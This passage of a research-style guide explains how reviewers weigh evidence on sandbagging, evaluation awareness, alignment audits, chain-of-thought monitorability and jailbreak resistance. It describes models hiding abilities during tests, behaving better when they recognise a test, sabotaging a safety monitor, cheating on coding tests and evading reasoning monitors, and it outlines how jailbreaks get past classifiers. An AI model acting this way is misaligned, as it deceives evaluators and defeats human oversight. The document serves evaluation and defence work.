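All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can with the attempts and tools it is given. If it performs below that level, which is called sandbagging, extra attempts or better tools may not reveal its real ability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers could cause sandbagging by accident, even in a model that isn't scheming. If a developer tries to remove a dangerous skill and does it badly, the model may keep the skill but stop showing it. If a developer trains a model not to refuse, but corrects only open refusals, the model may learn to give poor answers instead. A reviewer who asks for a version without refusals may then get one that looks cooperative but still underperforms. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail the tests.

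To study whether tests reach a model's real ability, researchers need models that they know have hidden abilities. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models for this in 2024. Such a model performs badly unless its input contains a password, so its makers can measure the hidden ability by supplying the password. People who don't know the password can then try to bring the ability out.

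### The auditing game

AISI and its partners ran a contest in detecting sandbagging, which Taylor and colleagues reported in December 2025. A red team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three harmless, and gave some of them distracting behaviours, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

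In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal computations. By the end, it was confident that only one of the five models was fit for release, but that model was a sandbagger. In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models.

| | Sandbaggers it flagged | Harmless models it cleared | Correct overall |
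|---|---|---|---|
| Without training the models | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| With training | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Coin flips would get 2.5 of the five models right on average. The team probably exaggerated its suspicions because the rules rewarded strong verdicts, and five models are far too few to establish a detection rate. Still, a reviewer can compare these results with the earlier standard, which required a likelihood ratio of 12 for a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous. In the second phase, the team cleared one in three harmless models and one in two sandbaggers, a ratio of about 0.7, so on these numbers a clean verdict from a skilled team is no evidence that a model is harmless.

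Reading transcripts failed because one of the sandbaggers made the same sort of mistakes as a genuinely weaker model. Prompting also failed, because harmless models often improved as much as the sandbaggers. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered the probes, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on their results.

Training worked much better. The blue team repeatedly trained each suspect model on a single correct solution to a test task, written by a stronger model. This fully restored the hidden ability of the sandbagger that underperformed on many tasks, and the team caught it. The other sandbagger underperformed only on hacking exercises, and the team ran out of time to try training on those. When the researchers did so afterwards, its score rose by about 35 percentage points, although sandbagging had lowered it by only 13.

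The overshoot shows why training is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Harmless models sometimes improved too, one of them by 10 points on a difficult science test, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But a reviewer estimating risk doesn't need to know whether the model was sandbagging or just learned quickly. If one worked example raises a model's score from 30 to 65, then 65 is the score to compare with the danger level.

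Training the sandbagging models to stop refusing did not raise their scores. Training on a different task could expose a model that underperformed on everything, but not one that underperformed only on certain tasks. So a developer that wants to rely on a low score on a task has to train the model on that task.

Real concealment could be easier or harder to catch than this. The red team trained the behaviour in directly, so the models never had to reason about hiding, and monitors had no such reasoning to read. A model that plans its deception in words may reveal it to monitors. But Taylor and colleagues warn that training may overcome a password lock more easily than a motive of the model's own, and a model with such a motive might resist the training. They also used only tests with clear right answers.

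That last limit especially affects the most capable models. The correct solutions in the game came from a stronger model, which the developer of the world's strongest model doesn't have. Human experts can write solutions for many tasks, but not for designing a novel weapon, where Anthropic still relies on an inability argument for Mythos 5.1. For such tasks, the method that worked in the game may be unavailable.

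### Recognising a test

To hide its ability only during tests, a model has to be able to tell them from ordinary use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by showing a model records of tests and of ordinary use and asking which is which. The standard score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

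In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first large measurement of how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 records and nine leading models. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. Li and colleagues improved the method and applied it to 12 models in 2026. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The strongest models of late 2026 weren't among the 12 and would probably score higher. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also found that larger models recognise tests more reliably.

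A rough calculation shows what such scores could mean for a capability test. Assume that the model's ratings of tests and of real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, and that its cutoff for calling something a test wrongly flags 1 real conversation in 20. It would then recognise about 54% of tests with an AUROC of 0.89, and about 75% with 0.95. Suppose the model can really solve 60% of the tasks but deliberately fails every one it recognises as a test. Its score would fall to about 28% with the lower AUROC and 15% with the higher one. A dangerous model could therefore score well below an alarm threshold even if it failed to recognise many of the tests.

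But a model that can recognise a test may not act on that recognition. Li and colleagues measured only the ability to recognise tests, and they asked models directly, so a model may notice much less when nobody asks. They treat their scores as an upper bound, assuming that the model answers honestly. Neither they nor anyone before them has tested that assumption. Recognising a test can also raise a model's score on it, because some models have used that recognition to cheat.

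Companies' own reports on whether models recognise tests are hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported on this evaluation awareness in 2026, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that they use different measures, some of what a model represents internally and some of what it says or does. The paper found internal signs of the distinction between tests and real use in all six models it examined. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of runs in which the model remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Such remarks give only a lower bound on recognition, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

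More realistic tests would help, but a capability test can only look so natural. Any model that has read about capture-the-flag exercises, for instance, can recognise one. Developers should therefore report how recognisable their tests are, and reviewers should assume by default that a leading model can recognise them.

### Grading the evidence

A reviewer can turn all this into a scale of credit, written down before the tests. Because the components of a margin multiply, it is convenient to apply the credit to the exponent. If a component has a default factor F and the evidence earns a share c of full credit, the new factor is

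F^(1 − c).

The factor stays at F with no credit and falls to 1 with full credit. The last column below starts from the illustrative factor of 5 used earlier, where the cut to 1.5 amounts to three-quarters credit. The shares of credit are a matter of judgement.

| Credit | Under-elicitation | Concealment by the model | A factor of 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One level of effort, scores still rising towards the danger level, or unexplained refusals and bugs | A low score with nothing suspicious in the transcripts | 5 |
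| One quarter | A version without refusals, tools as good as the attacker's, and failed runs read by hand | Training on correct solutions to every task the argument relies on, with the higher score used as the estimate | 3.3 |
| One half | The same, plus scores that level off within the attacker's budget | The same, after the method has worked on planted sandbaggers of similar ability, made by a separate team | 2.2 |
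| Three quarters | The same, plus further training for the dangerous task and an outside team with full access that found little more | The same success with models that began to hide their ability without anyone training them to | 1.5 |
| Full | A long record of retests in which nobody has drawn out noticeably more than this developer did | A known, very high detection rate for such models | 1 |

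OpenAI's study of gpt-oss would earn more than half credit in the under-elicitation column. It included a version of the model without refusals, elicitation training and some outside tests, though SecureBio only tested models that OpenAI had trained. Full credit is possible, but no developer yet has the record to earn it.

The concealment column gives less credit because the evidence is worse. A careful developer can earn a credit of a quarter today, and perhaps a half if it pays a separate team to build the planted sandbaggers. Nobody can meet the requirements in the last two rows. A reviewer who thinks concealment is unlikely in a particular model should choose a smaller starting factor and give reasons, rather than give generous credit for tests that can't detect concealment. This answers the objection that the column holds a developer responsible for a behaviour its model may never have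 shown.

One training run can provide evidence about both effort and concealment, but only for what it tested. A month of training on dangerous biology without correct solutions to the tested tasks is good evidence about effort but poor evidence about concealment. If no correct solutions exist, as with novel weapons, the concealment component stays at its full default however much the developer spends.

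## Interpretability findings and alignment audits

A model that hides an ability or an aim can appear harmless on any test of its outputs, so developers also look for evidence inside it. They use interpretability methods and alignment audits, in which people or AI agents search for hidden goals using those methods, ordinary conversation with the model, and sometimes its training data. Both bear mainly on the concealment component of the margin.

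### Reading and changing a model's internals

Each layer of a model represents every word or part of a word in the text it processes as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe. Researchers collect activations from texts that involve some concept, such as deception, and from texts that don't, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the sum passes a threshold. Probes take little compute to run, and they form the first layer of the internal monitoring that OpenAI describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). But a probe is trained to detect only one concept, and it may respond to something that merely accompanied that concept in the training texts.

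With a feature dictionary, researchers don't have to choose the concept in advance. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild each list of activations x from a large stock of patterns d:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each f is the strength of one pattern, and nearly all the f values are zero for any given word. Researchers label a pattern by reading the texts that activate it. For example, one pattern might stand for AI regulation and another for programming contests. The sum is approximate, and the part it leaves out has no label.

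Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. Researchers might subtract the average activations on dishonest answers from the average on honest ones to get a direction, then add a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. If the model becomes more honest, the direction affects its behaviour. A probe can't establish that, because it only finds a correlation.

Many leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is ordinary text, so a person or another model can read it without special tools.

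### What a clean audit is worth

As with password-locked models, researchers plant problems in models and count how often auditors find them, because nobody has a large collection of models that developed hidden goals naturally.

Suppose an audit catches 75% of planted problems and never raises a false alarm (these figures are invented). A harmless model always gets a clean result, and a model with a problem gets one 25% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, so a clean result divides the odds of a problem by four. If 200 of 1,000 models have a problem, the audit catches 150 and misses 50. It clears those 50 along with the 800 harmless models, so 5.9% of the 850 cleared models have a problem.

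A bad finding moves the estimate much further than a clean one. If the audit has no false alarms, a bad finding raises the chance of a problem from 20% to 100%. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models, a bad finding would still raise the chance to 79%. When an audit does better than guessing, its bad findings are more informative than its clean ones as long as the share of problems it misses is larger than the share of harmless models it flags. Researchers can also check a bad finding by reproducing the behaviour, but a clean one gives them nothing to reproduce.

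### Anthropic's auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. They gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward models used in training, even where those scores are mistaken. They first trained the model on invented documents about some fifty supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws, and it also exploited others described only in the documents. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective.

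Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective using feature dictionaries, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only converse with the model and didn't find the objective.

All four teams examined the same model, and they had different levels of access, so their three successes in four attempts don't give a catch rate like the 75% in the example above. The three teams with full access succeeded, and the one without it failed. No team examined a harmless model, so the game doesn't give a false-alarm rate either. The result is decent evidence that access matters, and a reviewer should give much less credit to outside auditors who had only a chat window.

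### Automated auditors

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, reports that an agent with interpretability and data-search tools solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in other models, but a person had to sort through the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

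In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in models, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave 56 models. An automated auditor investigated each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

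The table shows how much a clean result could be worth at these catch rates if the auditors never raised a false alarm.

| Auditor and target | Problems found | Clean result divides the odds by | Chance of a problem afterwards, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, hardest models, average across tools | 22.2% | 1.3 | 16% |
| AuditBench, conversation only | 35.5% | 1.6 | 14% |
| Anthropic's pooled agents, Marks game | 42% | 1.7 | 13% |
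| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% | 2.4 | 9.5% |
| Invented example | 75% | 4 | 5.9% |

These ratios are best cases, yet all of them are far below the earlier standard of 12. The AuditBench auditor would also have made ten guesses about a harmless model, so the benchmark measures whether it can name a problem, not whether it can tell that there is one. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A stronger auditor would probably do better, but a stronger target may also be better at hiding its problems.

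Interpretability tools raised the auditor's average success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts for the target to continue.

The success of an audit depends heavily on how the auditor uses its tools. In one case, a model was sceptical of AI regulation. A feature dictionary drew the auditor's attention to patterns about regulation and raised its success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, though two of the prompting tools reached 15 in 16. In another case, a model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The dictionary showed patterns about programming contests, but the auditor asked generic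 coding questions and missed the cheating. A developer should therefore report the catch rate of its whole audit, because a list of tools doesn't show whether the auditor used them well.

Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, responded by making the monitor's checks return nothing. A researcher working with an automated auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours.

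The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three. It usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it summarised about 2,100 of them. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A reviewer should ask for those transcripts too, since an average can look normal even when a few runs are alarming.

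Catching three out of three is encouraging, but by the same arithmetic as for a run of failed attempts, it rules out only miss rates above about 63% at the 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that an audit catches at least 75%, a developer would need 11 catches in a row. A ratio of 12 would require 35 in a row and no false alarms. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide, so the game doesn't test concealment.

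### Planted and natural problems

A planted problem may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, whereas a tendency that develops over months of ordinary training may be spread more widely. In the Marks game, the training data also contained documents about the flaws the model exploited, while a natural goal comes with no such description to search for. The auditors in these games also know that some of the models have a problem, but a developer's own staff may expect and hope to find nothing.

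In other ways, planted problems are harder to find than natural ones. Researchers train the models not to confess, while a model with a natural problem may never have had such training. Researchers can also choose behaviours that no auditor would think of, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects, while natural problems often come from predictable pressures, such as rewards for flattery or for passing tests by cheating. In the sabotage game, even the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, and Treutlein and colleagues say that the saboteurs would have been trivial to spot among models as well behaved as the released ones.

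There is no standard way to convert an audit's catch rate on planted problems into a catch rate on natural ones. A reviewer can require a developer to test its audit on several kinds of models with planted problems and use the lowest catch rate, unless the developer gives good reasons to think its own model resembles an easier kind. The choice of test models matters a great deal in AuditBench, where the best tool found 86.6% of the problems in the easiest group, but no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest group.

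### Suppressing test recognition

A model that recognises an audit as a test may behave better than usual. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns linked to noticing artificial or suspicious situations, suppressed them by steering, and ran behaviour tests again. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common, so the model had probably behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

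A reviewer should use the worse of the two results as the estimate. But steering can itself create problems. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to misalignment they didn't have, and the auditor's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% as it followed false leads. Developers should therefore repeat the test, steering in random directions at the same strength. If this changes the behaviour just as much, the original result is weak evidence about whether the model recognised the test.

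Planted behaviour can validate this method too. Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code in a distinctive style only when it believed it was being tested. Steering the model away from recognising tests made it write as it would in ordinary use. This is good evidence that the method can work, though a coding style is easier to plant and measure than a hidden aim.

A newer approach makes the test more realistic instead of altering the model. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tools and codebases. They scored realism by how often the auditor's transcripts were judged more realistic than real ones. The average rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, still short of the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The model's rate of cheating did not change significantly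 in the more realistic tests. Perhaps recognising a test had little effect on cheating, or perhaps the tests were still too easy to recognise.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading the chain of thought has been OpenAI's main way to check whether a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, justifies this in *An Alien Mind* (2026) by arguing that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning if training rewards only the results. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading this text can be far more effective than watching only actions and answers. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

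Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out relevant facts about a model's behaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose several ways to measure it in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In one, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. OpenAI combines the results into a score by multiplying the share of positive cases the monitor detects by the share of negative cases it correctly rules out.

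This score can mislead a reviewer who doesn't also see the two rates behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that one monitor catches 95% of misbehaviour and clears 63% of innocent runs, while another catches 63% and clears 95%. Both score about 0.6, but a clean result favours innocence by a likelihood ratio of about 13 (0.63/0.05) with the first monitor and 2.6 (0.95/0.37) with the second.

In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. By September, Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes:

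- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so training pressure can reach the reasoning too.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Models can solve harder problems without writing anything down.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether models can follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told not to think about a question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and still answered correctly. It also tends to write shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often writes none.

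Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of its ability to do so rather than its inclination. OpenAI judges the model better aligned than its predecessor. When a task needed written reasoning, Astra didn't seem able to disguise it as unrelated text. A monitor that also saw the model's actions, and that OpenAI had given a low threshold for flagging, missed almost no sabotage. Clean reasoning is therefore still useful evidence against complicated schemes, but it is weak evidence against harmful acts that the model can carry out without much thought.

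This evidence will probably weaken further. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better text prediction and some architecture changes help models reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give them more control over what they write. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. A reviewer should therefore not carry over any credit for monitorability from one model to the next.

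Astra's architecture has already caused a dispute. The model uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before it writes a word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that people on both sides had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability.

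*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that monitorability would be the first shared check under OpenAI's proposal of 30 November. This safeguard is already failing, but a check is most useful where companies might otherwise let a safeguard erode. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes an earlier version in which Pachocki suggested that developers stop at a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

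The proposal sets no pass mark for this check. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it won't accept a decline in monitoring beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it doesn't give the limit there. A usable standard could require monitors to catch a stated share of planted misbehaviour, at a stated false-alarm rate, when models are trying to evade them.

### How much assurance interpretability can give

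Supporters of interpretability hope for far more than the catch rates above. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. He set 2027 as Anthropic's target for methods that reliably detect most problems. Interpretability appeals to supporters because behaviour tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. If researchers could identify a model's goals in its internals, they might not need to find a situation in which it acts on them.

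Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the opposite the same year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He thinks current tools are too imprecise and doubts that researchers will find a way to show that deception is absent. A feature dictionary leaves part of every activation unexplained, for example, so failing to find a deceptive pattern doesn't mean there isn't one. The internals of more capable models may also be harder to read. Nanda doesn't expect other methods to be highly reliable either, and wants interpretability to be one of several layers of defence.

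The results so far support Nanda's view. Interpretability has helped auditors find problems, especially in the Marks game, but no published catch rate is nearly high enough for a clean result to provide strong assurance. Amodei's target is still some way off. A method that found most problems in varied, well-hidden cases would change this conclusion.

A reviewer may not need the reliability that Nanda considers out of reach. An audit with no false alarms needs a catch rate of about 92% to reach a ratio of 12. An audit with a ratio of 4 and a behaviour test with a ratio of 3 can also reach 12 together if their errors are independent. Two audits that both rely on the chain of thought don't have independent errors, because a model that has learned to control what it writes can fool both.

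### Which components the findings can shrink

Most of this evidence applies to concealment, and a developer can use some of it elsewhere.

| Evidence | Component | If the result is clean | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit for hidden goals | Concealment | A small cut, based on the catch rate for hard planted models | No cut, and a higher risk estimate |
| Behaviour tests with test recognition suppressed | Concealment | A small cut, if the method has worked on planted behaviour | The worse result becomes the estimate |
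| Probes for deliberate underperformance | Concealment | Almost no cut until someone has measured their error rates | Training on the suspect task before anyone uses its score |
| Written reasoning from failed capability tests | Under-elicitation | Some support for a cut, if it shows sustained attempts that failed for lack of skill | No cut until testers have fixed the bugs, refusals or early surrender |
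| Monitoring of written reasoning during use | Safeguard failure | A cut based on both error rates, for this model only | No cut, and a search for other safeguards |

Audits can also find things nobody was looking for. Anthropic's automated auditor found a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4 models, in which conversations drifted into mystical themes. That finding was harmless, but a dangerous one would add a new threat scenario to the risk estimate. A clean audit can't reduce the parts of the safety margin that cover missing scenarios or later capability gains.

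## Safeguard tests

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explains that once a model is too capable for its developer to argue that it can't cause severe harm, the developer needs a safety case based on safeguards. The safety margin then depends mainly on whether those safeguards hold, and the most useful evidence comes from people who try to get past them.

Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate AI models that block dangerous requests and answers. Slower monitors check conversations afterwards, and staff can ban accounts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these defences, and a universal jailbreak works on most dangerous questions in a field. To find jailbreaks before malicious users do, developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders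 who report flaws, and hire red-teamers to attack the model.

### Why the share of blocked attacks misleads

An attacker can keep trying to get past a safeguard, just as they can keep retrying a task that the model rarely completes. Against a hypothetical classifier that blocks 99% of attempts, 69 attempts give an attacker about a 50% chance of getting through at least once.

One answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If every answer takes 100 attempts on average, 30 answers take 3,000. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak after 100 attempts gets the other 29 answers with little extra effort. In both cases the classifier may have blocked 99% of the first 100 attempts, so a reviewer needs to know how much time, skill and money it takes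 to get a useful set of answers.

The blocked share also depends on which attacks the testers choose. Before switching on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions, and its classifiers blocked 99.7% of the results. Red-teamers and bounty hunters still found several methods that worked.

### What bans and detection change

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the developer also bans an account after 10 blocked attempts, and that the attacker needs five hours to get each new account through identity checks. The attacker now has a 9.6% chance of getting an answer before the first ban. The 3,000 attempts would use up about 300 accounts and 1,500 hours, even though the classifier has not improved.

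Bans do little against someone who arrives with a working jailbreak, because the classifier blocks few of that person's requests. Later detection may still help. If monitors have an independent 5% chance of noticing the misuse each day, they have a 79% chance of noticing a project that needs the model on 30 days. A jailbreak that also fools the monitors could keep the chance of detection near zero throughout the project.

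### What attackers have managed

In February 2025, Anthropic publicly challenged people to get past an early set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* instead gives 339 as the total number of participants, and reports that only one of the four winning teams used a fully universal jailbreak.

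The winners' answers were also less complete than those of an unguarded model on seven of the eight questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to bypass.

The UK AI Security Institute measures effort in a similar way, using its own experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known method worked. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new method. This is a fortyfold improvement, but the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

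Progress is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to attack. A developer therefore can't use a good result on biology to shrink the margin for cyberattacks, or assume that a more capable model will be better protected.

A reviewer should not treat Anthropic's 33 hours as a better result than the institute's 7, because the testers, questions and standard for success all differed. Hours can be compared only when the same kind of team attacks each system under the same rules.

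Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that an automated red-teaming system outperformed bounty hunters in attacks on the company's biological-weapons classifiers. The bounties ran between April and September 2026 and covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers, or 24 question-classifier pairs. In a comparison completed in October, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

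This is good evidence for the strength of Anthropic's test, but not of the classifiers. The company's summary doesn't report how much effort a universal jailbreak requires or how useful the extracted answers were. If attackers build similar automated systems, estimates of attack effort based on human red-teamers will be too high. A safety case that relies on "weeks of skilled work" should now include an automated attack with a budget the attacker could afford.

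As in alignment audits, access matters. Anthropic gave American and British government red-teamers the classifiers' scores for their attempts, which let them refine their attacks. It also found that longer collaborations exposed more complex flaws.

### How bad a jailbreak is

Reported jailbreaks can differ in which safeguards they defeat. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that testing had found no universal jailbreaks, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Within days, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes Anthropic's reply that it had no evidence of anyone bypassing its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely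 dangerous content. Both accounts could be accurate, because persuading a model not to refuse is easier than defeating the classifiers around it.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The level depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. Staff may raise the resulting level but not lower it. With a scale like this, a reviewer can specify beforehand which jailbreaks would end a margin reduction, instead of arguing afterwards about what counts as "jailbroken".

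### From attacker effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to turn hours of effort into an estimate of risk, for novice attackers with less than $30,000. Red-teamers work through a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long they take to get each answer. The red-teamers should be more skilled than the expected attackers, have at least the same resources, earn large rewards for success, and own no shares in the company.

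Bans would keep interrupting the red-teaming, so the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds the time they would need to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

The results go into a risk model. Let a be the number of attempts per year and D the expected damage from a successful one. Let f(t) describe how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected yearly damage is

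R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards change p(t). An attacker makes the same progress as with an unguarded model, but later, because evasion takes extra time. In this illustration, evasion doubles the time an attacker needs:

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success with no model | With the unguarded model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
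| 20 weeks | 40% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 40 weeks | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Weighted average | | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.8% |

Without safeguards, the model raises the average attacker's chance of success by 2.9 percentage points. Safeguards cut that increase by a factor of nearly 5, to 0.6 points.

Doubling the time is a generous assumption. The winners of Anthropic's challenge spent an average of 50 hours, which would add only about 6% to a 20-week project at 40 hours a week. Most of the protection in that challenge came from how few people could beat it at all, and that protection disappears once someone publishes or sells a working method.

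For this reason, Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release and search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example numbers, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough.

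Anthropic's figures suggest this is realistic for simple repairs. When Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took another one to two, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic expects fixing a fundamental flaw to take weeks to months, so the developer would have to be willing to restrict access in the meantime.

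The month also depends on the attack being slow. Anthropic expected that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. Such gaps would badly disrupt someone who needs advice throughout a long project, but someone who can collect every answer in one sitting only has to wait for a day when a jailbreak is available. Anthropic concedes that it protects less well against such short exchanges. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open problem, which makes their method hard to apply to many cyberattacks.

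They also call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. For example, nobody knows how many people attempt such attacks each year. But a reviewer can size the margin using the ratio of the added risk with safeguards to the added risk without them, because both a and D cancel out.

The ratio also gives a natural default for the safeguard-failure component. If the safeguards failed completely, the added risk in the example would rise from 0.6 to 2.9 points, so misjudging the safeguards can make the estimate too low by a factor of at most about 5. With 5 as the default, untested safeguards get no credit, because the margin cancels the whole benefit the developer claims for them. If a developer claims a hundredfold benefit, the default should be 100. The factor of 2 used for this component in earlier examples would suit safeguards that only halve the risk.

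### What the tests don't cover

Anthropic acknowledges in its current safety roadmap that attackers keep learning. It promises to keep its protections rigorous but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers" (Anthropic, 2026).

Most of these safeguards also fail against anyone who has the model's parameters, as with the open models discussed earlier. According to Davies, open models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Someone who steals a closed model has the same advantages. Safeguard tests on the company's own service therefore justify no reduction for an open release, and a closed model needs separate evidence that it is secure against theft.

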